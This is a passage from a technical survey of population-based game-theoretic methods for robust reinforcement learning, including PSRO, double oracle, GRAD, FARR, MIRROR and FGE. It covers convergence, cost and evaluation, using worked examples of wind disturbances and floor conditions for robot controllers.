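The restricted game now has the right value, 1, but it doesn't determine the wind's mixture. If the wind plays +1 with probability s, the stored controllers u = −1, 0 and +1 have expected costs of 4(1 − s), 1 and 4s. When s is between 1/4 and 3/4, none of these costs is below 1, so every such mixture is part of an equilibrium of the restricted game.

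In the full game, the controller can also play values of u that nobody has stored. Its best response is u = 1 − 2s, which costs 4s(1 − s). Against u = 0 the wind can never cause a cost above 1, so the exploitability is

$$1-4s(1-s)=(1-2s)^2 .$$

Only the even mixture has zero exploitability. If the solver returns it, the method stops. If the solver returns s = 3/4, the exploitability is 0.25 and the method adds u = −0.5, which narrows the allowed range of s to between 1/4 and 5/8. A solver that again picks the largest allowed s reduces the exploitability to 0.0625, and the method adds u = −0.25. Each further round divides the exploitability by four, so it approaches zero but never reaches it.

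The controller gains nothing from these extra rounds. Once u = 0 is in the population, always playing it is the only way to guarantee a cost of 1, and the solver finds this strategy whatever the wind's mixture. Exploitability measures both players' errors, so it can remain positive after the controller's strategy is optimal.

Lanctot and colleagues worry that responses trained only against an equilibrium of the restricted game will overfit to that equilibrium. Their solvers therefore give every stored policy a minimum probability of γ divided by the number of policies. In experiments on a small poker game, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability for a parallel version of their method.

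This forced exploration helps training, but the resulting mixture may be a poor choice for deployment. With three stored controllers, γ = 0.4 forces the controller in the wind example to play −1 and +1 at least 13% of the time each, which raises its worst-case average cost from 1 to 1.27. Bighashdel and colleagues describe a proposal to judge every population by the least exploitable mixture it contains, regardless of which solver guided training.

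### Guarantees and worst cases

In a finite game, double oracle with exact best responses always reaches an equilibrium. Every round except the last adds at least one new strategy, so the method must eventually stop. When it stops, each player's population already contains a best response, in the full game, to the opponent's mixture. The mixtures are an equilibrium of the game restricted to these populations, so neither player can gain by switching to that best response or to any other strategy.

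The proof allows for the method storing every strategy first. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium uses all three. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, give a six-strategy version in which each strategy beats the one before it in a cycle, and conclude that any method that adds only pure strategies must add all six. That isn't quite right, because an even mixture of the first, third and fifth strategies is also an equilibrium, so the method never needs five rounds of additions if the solver finds this mixture. With five or seven strategies in the cycle, the only equilibrium uses them all.

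*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds double oracle needs can grow exponentially in games with many steps and hidden information. As in the wind example, the bounds depend on which equilibrium or best response the method picks when there are several.

A better solver can't remove the problem if it uses only the payoff table. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any such solver and any number N, there is a game with N strategies per player in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to store all N. They also show that some of these games have an equilibrium that uses only a small number of strategies, S. A different solver could reach it in at most S + 2 rounds, but would need payoffs for strategies that PSRO hasn't found. Each of these games is built to be hard for a particular solver, so the theorem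 doesn't predict how many rounds a typical control task needs.

Robots have infinitely many strategies, so the finite proof doesn't apply to them. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extends it to games with continuous payoffs and closed, bounded strategy sets. For any positive ε, the method always brings the gap between the bounds down to ε or less in a finite number of rounds, and each player's mixture then contains finitely many strategies. The method may run forever if the gap must be exactly zero, as it does in the wind example with an unhelpful solver.

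Even if the run never ends, some subsequence of the mixtures converges to an equilibrium. The whole sequence may not converge, because the method can keep switching between equally good strategies. The gap may not shrink in every round, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

One of the test games used by Adam and colleagues resembles the wind example. At equilibrium, one player always plays 0.2, and the other plays +1 with probability 78% and −1 with probability 22%. Double oracle found the game's value much faster than fictitious play. In a game about dividing forces among battlefields, double oracle converged much faster from three well-chosen starting strategies than from a random start.

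### When responses and payoffs are only estimates

Reinforcement learning rarely finds an exact best response. Weaker responses make the estimated gap too small, so PSRO may stop too early. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term *resource-bounded equilibrium* for a pair of mixtures that neither player can improve on with the available computation.

In the wind example, a new wind that starts as a copy of w = +1 and is trained by gradient steps gets stuck at +1, as it can in alternating training, so PSRO stops in round 1. The same gradient steps would have reached −1 from any start below +1. Copying an old policy saves training time, but a response trained from scratch is more likely to find a different disturbance.

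Occasional failures matter less if training continues. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with an equilibrium solver still converges in finite games if each attempt has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. However, convergence can take very many attempts, and a designer may be able to run only ten.

Small errors in the payoff table can also have large effects. In round 4 of the wind example, u = 0 has a cost of exactly 1 against either wind. If simulation noise changes these entries to 0.99 against +1 and 1.01 against −1, the table has only one equilibrium, in which the wind plays +1 about 25% of the time. The exploitability is about 0.26, even though no entry in the table is wrong by more than 1%. An entropy bonus in the solver helps. At a temperature of 0.1, it brings the wind's probability of playing +1 back up to 45%.

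Such errors are likely for a robot. If returns vary with a standard deviation of 1,000 points, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 100 points, and reducing that to 10 points takes 10,000 episodes.

### The cost of ten controllers and ten adversaries

Growing each population from one untrained policy to ten takes nine rounds of two training runs each, or 18 runs. Testing the final mixtures takes two more, since the upper and lower bounds each require a new best response. The final payoff table has 100 entries, 19 of which are added in the last round because each new policy has to play every policy on the other side.

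In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) give typical figures for small games. They trained each response for 100,000 episodes in two of their three games and estimated each table entry using 1,000 to 3,000 episodes. At those settings, the 20 training runs take 2 million episodes and the table takes another 100,000 to 300,000. When they compared PSRO with their own method, they left the evaluation episodes out of PSRO's total, which understated how many episodes it used.

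Robots need more simulation. Vinitsky and colleagues trained a controller and its adversary population together for about 70 million simulated steps. If every PSRO response took that many, 20 runs would take 1.4 billion steps. Filling in the table could take another 100 million, at 1,000 episodes per pairing and up to 1,000 steps per episode. The two runs in a round can happen in parallel, but each round has to wait for the previous one, so even with unlimited computers the process would take as long as ten consecutive training runs.

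### Faster training and less simulation

*Pipeline PSRO* reduces training time by training several policies at once. As Bighashdel and colleagues describe it, each policy has a level and trains against the equilibrium mixture of the policies at lower levels, which may still be learning. By the time the lower levels finish, the higher ones are already partly trained. The method reached state-of-the-art results in Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Lanctot and colleagues earlier proposed a similar scheme that fixes the number of levels in advance and estimates the mixtures during training without a full payoff table. Its processes use slightly outdated copies of one another's policies, which may be why its exploitability stopped improving earlier than that of a rival method.

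Other variants need less simulation. Efficient PSRO skips table entries it doesn't need for choosing the next training mixture. NeuPL stores the whole population in one network, so a new policy can reuse skills that earlier ones learned, such as walking. Sharing weights might also make the policies more alike, which is a drawback if the aim is to collect different disturbances.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the simulated experience needed to compute best responses. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), large language models generate interpretable policies as code.

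### Steadier progress

Double oracle can make its mixtures more exploitable before it improves them. McAleer and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the second strategy beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and all other pairings tie. If both players have only the first strategy, the exploitability is 2. After they add the second, the restricted equilibrium uses only that strategy, and the exploitability rises to 4 because the third strategy beats it.

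*Anytime PSRO* instead looks for the mixture of stored policies with the best worst-case result against opponents in the full game. In this example it plays the first strategy two thirds of the time and the second one third, which lowers the exploitability to 4/3. With exact computation, exploitability never rises, because the old mixtures remain available when a policy is added. In the wind example, this rule also determines the wind's mixture in round 4, because only the even mixture holds the controller's cost at 1 when the controller may play any u.

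The practical version trains one response while repeatedly adjusting the mixture against it, and has no such guarantee. It also needs new responses. Against the two-thirds mixture, the second and third strategies do equally well, so a method that keeps choosing the second stays at 4/3.

Bighashdel and colleagues report the objection that steady progress isn't by itself a reason to train against the population's least exploitable mixture in every round. As the population grows, that mixture never becomes more exploitable, whichever solver guides the training, so one could train with ordinary PSRO and compute the mixture only at the end.

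*Online Double Oracle* replaces the equilibrium solver with an online learning rule. The rule bounds a player's average loss over T rounds relative to its best fixed strategy. The bound shrinks as √(k log k / T), where k can be much smaller than the total number of strategies.

### Adding better policies

PSRO and Anytime PSRO normally add deterministic policies, so a population may need many of them before it can represent an equilibrium. *Self-Play PSRO* also adds a mixed strategy in each round. While the opponent's new response learns to beat the current mixture, an extra policy learns to beat that response. The method stores the average of everything the extra policy played during training as the mixed strategy. The extra policy learns from the same episodes, so this takes more computation but no more simulation.

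McAleer and colleagues report that the method often needs far fewer rounds than Anytime PSRO. In a small poker game with 9,457 states, its advantage appeared in the first round. For robots, the way the average is stored matters, because drawing one saved version of the policy per episode preserves steady winds from either side, while a memoryless network trained to imitate all the versions may blend them into gusts that cancel out.

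*Global PSRO*, by Zhang and colleagues, tests several candidate responses before adding one to the population. A single network learns responses to several mixtures, one from an ordinary solver and the rest random. For each response, the method estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be if that response joined the population. It then adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

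The comparison below uses Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards, and gives every method the same number of simulated steps. The figures are the estimated exploitability of the best mixture in each population, averaged over four runs and divided by the number of players:

| Method | After 19 million steps | After 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, equilibrium solver | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
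| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL, equilibrium solver | 0.337 | 0.142 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |

Anytime PSRO was ahead of ordinary PSRO early on but had no real advantage by the end. NeuPL did better than both. Because NeuPL and Global PSRO both share one network, sharing can't explain most of Global PSRO's lead. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on smaller games, performance dropped sharply when they picked a candidate at random instead of by its estimated value. In the smallest game, a poker game with three cards, ordinary PSRO was about as good as Global PSRO.

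These are card games, in which a best response takes relatively little training. For a walking robot, training and testing several candidates per round could use up the simulation needed to train one good response.

### Which controller to deploy

PSRO ends with a mixture of controllers, and its guarantee applies to that mixture. If the robot draws a new controller for every episode, its average cost stays below the upper bound against any adversary that can't see the draw. The method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) returns such a mixture, made up of patrol plans for rangers who protect wildlife.

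A robot that keeps the first controller it draws loses this guarantee. In round 3 of the wind example, the even mixture of u = −1 and u = +1 has a worst-case average cost of 2, but either controller alone has a worst-case cost of 4.

*Distillation* trains a single network to reproduce the mixture. By Kuhn's theorem, a network with full memory can in principle copy the mixture exactly and so keep its average guarantee.

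A distilled network without memory may behave differently from every controller in the mixture. If half the controllers pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, a network that imitates their average action steers into it. But in the wind example, averaging −1 and +1 gives 0, which is better than either. The distilled network therefore needs its own test against newly trained adversaries.

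The newest controller can do badly in the worst case, though it is the simplest one to install, because it is a best response to the adversaries' latest mixture and exploits any imbalance in that mixture. If the wind plays +1 with probability 3/4, the newest controller is u = −0.5, with a worst-case cost of 2.25, even though the population already contains u = 0, which has a lower worst-case cost. In laser tag, Lanctot and colleagues found that the full mixture did better than the newest policy when matched with players from other training runs on two of three maps, and slightly worse on the third.

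A designer who can install only one controller can instead compare the stored controllers by their worst results in the payoff table. In round 4 of the wind example, u = 0 has the best worst result. But the table covers only stored adversaries, so the designer should train a new adversary against each leading candidate before choosing.

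## Response oracles applied to disturbances and uncertain models

Most tests of response oracles use card and board games, but three systems apply them to control. GRAD trains walking robots against disturbances that change slowly. In FARR and MIRROR, the adversary instead chooses the model's parameters, and some choices may make the task very hard or impossible.

### Disturbances that change slowly

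A wind rarely reverses within a fraction of a second, yet most training methods let the adversary push left at one step and right at the next. Liang and colleagues add a second limit in GRAD, short for "game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense". Write d_t for the disturbance that the adversary adds to the controller's observation or action at step t. A *temporally coupled* disturbance satisfies

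$$\lVert d_t\rVert\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert d_{t+1}-d_t\rVert\le\bar\varepsilon .$$

The disturbance can be no larger than ε and can change by at most ε̄ in one step. GRAD normally sets ε̄ to ε/5, so a full reversal takes ten steps. Some smaller tasks use ε/10, and switching between the two values changed final performance by at most 5%.

Like the steady wind earlier, pushes in one direction build up, and they build up even faster if they change a robot's velocity. If each push changes the velocity by one unit per step and the robot doesn't correct for it, 100 pushes in the same direction move the robot 5,050 units, while 100 pushes that alternate between left and right move it only 50.

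However, a controller that can work out the current disturbance benefits from the second limit. In the repeated wind example, the controller observes each wind after acting. If the wind changes by at most 0.2 per step, cancelling the last observed wind keeps the loss to at most 0.04 per step after the first. If the wind can change freely, the best the controller can guarantee is an average loss of 1 per step. A controller designed for freely changing wind plays u = 0 at every step, so it loses 1 per step against a steady full wind. This fits the view of Liang and colleagues that defences designed for uncoupled disturbances are too conservative here.

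The second limit also makes the game partially observable. The last disturbance determines which ones can come next, but the controller doesn't see it. If the adversary alters observations, the controller doesn't see the robot's true state either. It has to infer what it can't see from what has happened so far, so GRAD gives the controller and the adversary recurrent networks, which have a memory.

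Liang and colleagues found that loosening the second limit made attacks weaker. Their attacks on controllers trained with WocaR-PPO, a defence against altered observations, did considerable damage at ε̄ = 0.02 but less at larger values. In principle, the limit can't make an adversary stronger, because an adversary without it but with the same memory could play every coupled disturbance and many others. The less restricted adversaries must therefore have missed stronger attacks that were available to them. Coupling seems to help by narrowing the search to sustained disturbances.

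### How GRAD trains

GRAD follows the PSRO loop and returns a mixture of controllers. Its adversaries must stay within both limits, ε and ε̄, which start at zero and reach their full values halfway through training, so the first policies face only weak disturbances. Both players learn with PPO.

To alter observations, the adversary first uses a network called the director to choose how the controller's action should change. A second procedure then finds a small change in the observation that moves the action in that direction. When the adversary disturbs both observations and actions, the director's choice guides both changes, so the adversary has no more to learn than one that disturbs only observations or only actions.

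The main rival method is *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA). Like RARL, it alternates between the two players, training each briefly, and keeps no old versions. GRAD instead trains each new policy for longer against a fixed mixture, so the policy can get closer to a best response.

### Results against newly trained adversaries

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on all five MuJoCo robots. They trained each method with ten seeds and report the median. For each finished controller, they trained new adversaries with and without the second limit, then averaged the return over 100 episodes. Their standard deviations measure variation between episodes, not between training runs.

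GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest baseline's under coupled disturbances of the observations. It also performed well without disturbances, especially on Humanoid.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that robustness to action disturbances has received less attention. For these disturbances, GRAD's baselines were WocaR-PPO and the two methods of Tessler and colleagues from 2019. On Humanoid, GRAD outperformed the baselines by 17% under uncoupled disturbances and 40% under coupled ones.

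In another test, random noise replaced the controller's action at up to 20% of steps. GRAD was more robust than the action baselines across this range, although it had not trained on such replacements.

The fourth test disturbed observations and actions together. GRAD had the highest return on all five robots under uncoupled disturbances, with a lead of more than 20% on Humanoid. Under coupled disturbances, it led by at least 10% on every robot and by 30% on several.

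Liang and colleagues also tried an observation attack in which each disturbance had to stay close to the average of the previous ten. The returns were:

| Robot | ATLA | WocaR-PPO | GRAD | GRAD's lead over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 | 20% |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 | 5% |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 | 12% |
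| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 | 36% |

GRAD's average lead is 19%, less than half its 45% lead in the main test, but it still came first on every robot. Neither GRAD nor the baselines had trained on this kind of attack.

Changes to the robot's body gave more mixed results. The baselines here were two versions of a method designed for inaccurate simulators. With stiffer legs, GRAD's Hopper earned a return of 2,692, compared with 2,359 for the better baseline. With a stiffer foot, its Walker2d earned 4,204 against 4,129, a difference well within the spread. When the experimenters restricted Half-Cheetah's back motor, GRAD earned 1,369 against 1,143. But this was 77% below the 6,047 it earned with the normal motor, so its training gave little protection against a motor that can no longer deliver the force the controller commands.

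### Did the population cause the gains?

GRAD trains on coupled disturbances and keeps populations of policies, so either could explain its lead. Liang and colleagues retrained the ATLA method with GRAD's coupled adversary for disturbed observations. Their ATLA baseline for disturbances to both observations and actions also trained on coupled disturbances. GRAD did better than both baselines, so coupled disturbances alone can't account for its results.

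The action tests have no such baseline, so GRAD's 40% lead on Humanoid may come partly from having trained against coupled disturbances. Its 17% lead under uncoupled disturbances is harder to explain this way, since GRAD had not trained on those.

The amount of training is another possible explanation. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three easier robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid. The ATLA baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on task difficulty, so GRAD had at least twice as many steps on Ant and Humanoid. An ATLA run with the same coupled adversary and number of steps would show how much the stored policies contribute.

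The convergence proof for GRAD does little to settle the question. Suppose a designer accepts an exploitability of δ, and each learned response is within δ/4 of a true best response. The estimated exploitability is then too low by at most δ/4 for each player, so if training stops when the estimate is below δ/2, the true exploitability is below δ. To show that training does stop, Liang and colleagues reuse the finite-game argument for double oracle, assuming a finite horizon and discrete actions.

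That argument also needs a finite set of observations, because a policy can respond differently to each one. Even then, with two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps, there are 2,046 observation histories and 2^2,046 deterministic policies. The robots in the tests have continuous observations and actions, so the proof doesn't cover them. Adam and colleagues' theorem for continuous games doesn't cover them either, because it assumes exact best responses.

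### Three ways to define the worst case

An adversary that picks the simulator's parameters raises a problem that limits on a force can hide: some settings may be impossible for any controller. Suppose a robot must cross a floor that may be firm, slippery or blocked, and that it can wait, walk carefully or walk fast. The returns are:

| Controller | Firm | Slippery | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
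| Careful | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Fast | 100 | 10 | −10 |
| Best possible | 100 | 50 | 0 |

A controller that maximizes its *worst-case return* must assume that the adversary will block the floor. Any attempt to walk would then lose 10, so the controller waits. This guarantees a return of 0, but the controller never crosses the floor, even when it could.

The second objective is the *feasible worst case*, which excludes settings where even the best controller's return is below a threshold λ. With λ = 20, the blocked floor is excluded, so the adversary makes the floor slippery, and the controller walks carefully for a return of 50.

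*Regret* is the difference between the best possible return in a setting and the return the controller actually gets. The regrets in this example are:

| Controller | Firm | Slippery | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Careful | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Fast | 0 | 40 | 10 |

Careful and fast walking each have a maximum regret of 40. Choosing between them by coin flip gives an average regret of 20 on a firm or slippery floor and 10 on a blocked one. This coin flip is the controller's equilibrium strategy, and the adversary's is to make the floor firm or slippery with equal probability. The adversary never blocks the floor because no controller could do much better than the coin flip there.

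Each objective therefore leads to a different controller, and none is right for every purpose. The coin flip earns only 30 on average on a slippery floor, where careful walking earns 50. If the robot flips the coin once and keeps the result, its maximum regret is 40 again. The feasible worst case depends on λ. The controller waits at λ = 0, where the blocked floor counts, and walks fast at λ = 60, where only the firm floor counts.

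For a fixed mixture of settings, however, the controller's best response is the same under all three objectives, because the controller doesn't affect a setting's best possible return or its feasibility. The objective therefore affects training only through the adversary's mixture.

### FARR: leaving out impossible tasks

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, consider the worst case among feasible environments. They give the example of a warehouse robot whose adversary could put an item out of reach or block a corridor forever. Writing rules against every impossible layout would be hard, so their method, FARR, lets the adversary choose such layouts but penalizes it for doing so.

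Write ξ for the simulator's settings and V(ξ) for the best return any controller can get under them. The controller's payoff in the FARR game is

$$J^{\lambda}_{\xi}(\theta)=\begin{cases}C & \text{if } V(\xi)<\lambda,\\ J_{\xi}(\theta) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If C is larger than any return the controller could earn, an infeasible setting is always worse for the adversary than a feasible one, so the adversary never uses infeasible settings at equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the game that allows only feasible settings, provided at least one setting is feasible. The method therefore doesn't require a list of feasible settings in advance.

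FARR solves the game with a variant of PSRO. Each round trains one controller against the current mixture of settings and adds three new settings drawn at random. FARR also trains a separate controller for each new setting to estimate V(ξ), so a round on Hopper takes four training runs of about 6 million steps each.

Errors in V(ξ) are mostly underestimates. If a separate controller learns badly, a feasible setting can look infeasible, and the main controller then does not train on it. An infeasible setting is unlikely to look feasible if FARR averages over enough episodes, because a controller that reaches λ shows that the setting is feasible.

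The first test, Lava World, is a small platform surrounded by lava on a five-by-five grid. The adversary hides a goal, possibly in the lava. The robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, and 15 points if it enters lava, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 20 steps. Because λ is −10, goals in lava are infeasible.

With worst-case return as the objective, the adversary always hid the goal in lava. The robot learned to jump in immediately, since searching the platform would only have lowered its return. Domain randomization produced the same behaviour because most cells are lava. Minimizing regret led to mostly feasible goals, but not in the proportions needed to maximize worst-case return on them. FARR had the best worst-case return on feasible goals.

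Both players need mixtures here, because the robot would walk straight to a goal that was always in the same cell, and the adversary would hide the goal in the last cell of any fixed search order. Lanier and colleagues also trained the players continuously against each other instead of storing old policies. Under both the FARR and regret objectives, the policies cycled, stayed nearly deterministic for most of training and never got the worst-case average above −9.

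The second test used Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. At every step, the simulator draws a horizontal force between −100 and 100 from a beta distribution. The adversary sets the distribution's two parameters once per episode. It can produce a nearly constant push of 100 in one direction, or full-strength pushes whose direction changes at random from step to step. Some choices make walking almost impossible. The controllers have memory and can adapt to the kind of force applied.

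Lanier and colleagues trained seven controllers on each of 121 settings to find out which were actually feasible. This took 847 training runs per robot, or about 5 billion steps for Hopper. They then scored each method by its return in the worst feasible setting, using three values of λ for each robot.

FARR performed well throughout, while maximizing worst-case return consistently failed because the adversary kept choosing impossible forces. At the highest thresholds, domain randomization and regret also did well on Hopper (λ = 600), as did regret on Half-Cheetah (λ = 1,000). A high threshold leaves only the milder forces, so it makes sense that the choice of training distribution mattered less there.

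FARR's final mixture contained settings well inside the feasible region as well as at its edge. A controller trained only at the edge might not learn to handle milder forces.

FARR's main weakness is that it draws its settings at random instead of searching for harmful ones. This is manageable with two parameters, but with dozens, random draws would rarely hit a small harmful region. The designer must also choose the threshold λ. Lanier and colleagues argue that one threshold is easier to choose than limits on many parameters, but in their tests they assume that the task's requirements determine λ.

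### MIRROR: minimizing regret in patrol planning

MIRROR, the patrol-planning method of Xu and colleagues, needs no threshold. It looks for the mixture of patrol plans p with the smallest maximum regret:

$$\min_p\max_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\left[V(\xi)-J_\xi(\theta)\right].$$

Here θ is a patrol policy and ξ describes how attractive each square kilometre of a park is to poachers. The return is the amount of wildlife left at the end of the planning period. The poachers follow a fixed behavioural model rather than playing the game themselves, and the adversary, called nature, chooses that model's unknown parameters from given ranges.

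Xu and colleagues built the model from seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, including 138,000 GPS positions of patrols. More patrolling in an area was followed by less poaching there but more in neighbouring areas. A patrol plan therefore has to account for where poachers may go next.

Training a new patrol policy is an ordinary learning problem, because the best possible return does not depend on the policy being trained. Nature's task is harder because every change to the parameters also changes the best policy, so in principle nature would have to train a new policy each time. MIRROR instead learns the parameters together with an alternative policy, which serves as an estimate of the best one. Each training phase updates the parameters, the alternative policy or both.

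This estimate can be poor. Xu and colleagues noticed that a policy trained for one set of parameters sometimes did better on a second set than the policy trained for that second set. MIRROR therefore also trains policies on slightly changed parameters and adds these policies to the population. Extra policies don't make the exact solution worse because the solver can give them zero probability.

If its best responses are exact, MIRROR comes within any chosen positive error of the smallest possible maximum regret after finitely many rounds. The proof relies on Adam and colleagues' theorem. In practice, MIRROR stops after at most ten rounds and learns approximate responses.

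The experiments simulate parks with 25 to 100 areas and average over 30 trials. MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every configuration. Its regret rose only slightly with longer planning periods, much less than the baselines' did. One baseline used the same kind of regret-seeking adversary without a mixture, so using regret as the objective was not enough to match MIRROR.

However, the scoring favours MIRROR. Its population starts with the baseline policies, and its solver chooses the mixture with the smallest maximum regret in the payoff table. Xu and colleagues then measured every method's regret on a table that includes the baselines and the extra policies. If MIRROR solved that same table, it couldn't have scored worse than any single policy in it. The table also uses the best stored policy in place of the true optimum, which makes every method's regret look smaller. A stronger test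 would have used new parameters, and new policies trained after MIRROR had fixed its mixture.

The simulated deterrence may also be too strong. The standard configuration uses a coefficient of −5 for the effect of past patrols, while estimates from the park's records lie between about −0.04 and −0.31. But the two coefficients may be based on different scales of patrol effort, and the experiments also included other deterrence strengths.

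### Learning which conditions are survivable

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem as FARR, but for tasks where the only aim is to avoid failure, such as a crash. Its method, feasibility-guided exploration (FGE), tries to find the largest set of conditions in which a controller can stay safe and to train a controller for all of them. It keeps one controller and a growing store of difficult conditions.

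Training conditions come from three sources:

1. The designer's original distribution.
2. Conditions that may be infeasible because no controller has yet survived them.
3. Stored conditions that seemed feasible but where an earlier version of the controller did badly.

To extend the store, FGE draws a batch of conditions that it predicts are feasible and adds the one where the current controller's predicted performance is worst. Because the controller trains on all stored conditions with equal weight, this part resembles fictitious play. On a small test game in which plain gradient play circles forever, FGE's controller converged to the equilibrium. The general proof assumes a convex-concave payoff and exact worst cases, and neither assumption holds for neural-network controllers.

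FGE judges whether each condition is feasible without a separate training run. It assumes deterministic dynamics, so a single safe episode proves that a condition is feasible, but a failure is inconclusive because the controller may be too weak. FGE therefore trains a classifier on all past successes along with the latest successes and failures, which keeps the classifier from labeling a solved condition infeasible after a later failure.

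The tests included Hopper, a driving task and a fixed-wing aircraft simulator, and the baselines included FARR, RARL and domain randomization. In MuJoCo tasks, FGE's controllers stayed safe in over 50% more of the difficult conditions than those of the best earlier method. RARL made the second-largest gains on difficult conditions in three of five tasks but consistently lost the most on easy ones. In the driving task, FGE learned a rare manoeuvre in which the car has to overtake through a narrow gap.

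So and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the search for unsolved conditions, the controller stayed safe in far fewer conditions. Without the store of past failures, it lost more of the easy conditions and training became unstable. In these tests, the search mainly helped the controller learn new skills, and the store helped it keep them.

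## How overfitting and cycling are measured, and what comparisons show

The return at the end of training is a poor guide to robustness, because a controller that has learned to counter just its own adversary scores well. Researchers therefore test finished controllers under new conditions, such as against adversaries from other training runs, against newly trained adversaries or in modified simulators. A controller can pass one of these tests and fail another. None of them detects cycling, which researchers can see only by comparing many stages of one training run.

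### Swapping adversaries between training runs

In a *swap test*, the experimenter trains with the same method several times from different random starts, then plays every controller against the adversaries from every run. The results form a square table, with each controller's returns against the adversaries it trained with on the diagonal. If returns are high on the diagonal and low elsewhere, the controllers have overfitted.

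Vinitsky and colleagues made one such table for policies trained against a single adversary and another for RAP policies trained against three, using 20 trials per cell. The single-adversary policies earned high returns against the adversary from their own run, but their returns fell sharply against the adversary from any other run. Returns for the RAP policies stayed fairly even across the table.

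Uniform returns could also mean that the three adversaries were weaker because they had to share the training episodes. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this and respond with transfer tests, in which population-trained controllers performed better under changed mass and friction. These tests are convincing for Hopper, where the gain was large, but not for Ant, where there was almost none. A more direct check would be to test the population-trained controllers against the adversaries from the single-adversary runs. If returns stayed high, that would rule out weak adversaries as the explanation.

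Averaging also makes the population look better. Each cell of the three-adversary table averages over all three adversaries from a run, so it can hide one that does serious harm. In the wind example, suppose one run ends with two winds at +1 and one at −1, and another run ends with the reverse. The controllers settle at u = −1/3 and u = +1/3. Each has an average cost of 0.89 against its own winds and 1.33 against the other run's, a modest gap. But each controller's cost under its worst wind is 1.78.

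A swap test also can't find weaknesses that all the runs share. If two runs both end with the wind at +1 and the controller at −1, swapping leaves the cost at 0, although a wind at −1 would raise it to 4. Adding runs helps if chance decides the wind's direction in each run, but not if every adversary misses the same disturbance.

### Joint-policy correlation

Lanctot and colleagues turned the swap test into a single number. If D is the average return on the diagonal and O is the average elsewhere, the proportion lost by meeting unfamiliar opponents is

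$$\frac{D-O}{D}.$$

They trained pairs of players by *independent reinforcement learning*, in which each player treats the other as part of its surroundings. They compared these pairs with players from the parallel version of their response-oracle method, using ten levels. Three of their maps show how much the results varied:

| Game and map | Training | Own opponent | Other opponents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
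| Laser tag, "small2" | Independent | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, "small2" | Response oracles | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| Laser tag, "small4" | Independent | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Laser tag, "small4" | Response oracles | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |
| Gathering | Independent | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |

In laser tag, the oracle method removed most of the loss and only slightly lowered returns against familiar opponents. In Gathering, where players collect apples, there was hardly any loss to remove. Overfitting therefore depends on the game as well as the training method.

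These games are not zero-sum, so a high return on the diagonal may partly reflect habits that help both players. In robust control, the adversary tries to keep that return low.

The ratio also depends on where the reward scale starts. Suppose a Hopper earns 3,000 against its own adversary and 1,000 against others, a loss of 67%. If the designer stops counting the one point per step it gets for staying upright, the returns over 1,000 steps become 2,000 and 0, a loss of 100%, although the robot moves as before.

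### Training a new adversary against a frozen controller

Dong and colleagues used a more demanding test for ROLAH, training a new adversary against the frozen controller. If the new adversary is weak, the controller looks safer than it is.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained new opponents against simulated humanoids that compete in games such as sumo wrestling. The humanoids had already trained for at least 680 million steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The new opponents learned to beat them reliably in several games with less than 3% as much training. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the new blocker won 86% of the time by staying on the ground in poses that confused the runner. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won nearly every time.

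Extra training against the new blocker protected the runner from it, but repeating the attack produced another blocker, which won by tripping the runner. Training against stored past opponents therefore does not guarantee robustness. However, these opponents could mislead the runner by changing what it saw, which an adversary that only applies small forces cannot do directly.

The outcome of the test can depend heavily on how the new adversary learns. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* attacks each controller with adversaries that distort its observations. Some of these adversaries learned with SAC and others with PPO. The controllers below all used a defence that penalizes them for reacting strongly to small changes in what they observe. For each learning algorithm, the table gives the lower return from two types of attack:

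| Controller | Adversaries trained with SAC | Adversaries trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, trained with PPO | 281 | 3,967 |
| Hopper, trained with PPO | 3,278 | 1,528 |
| Ant, trained with SAC | 68 | 1,045 |

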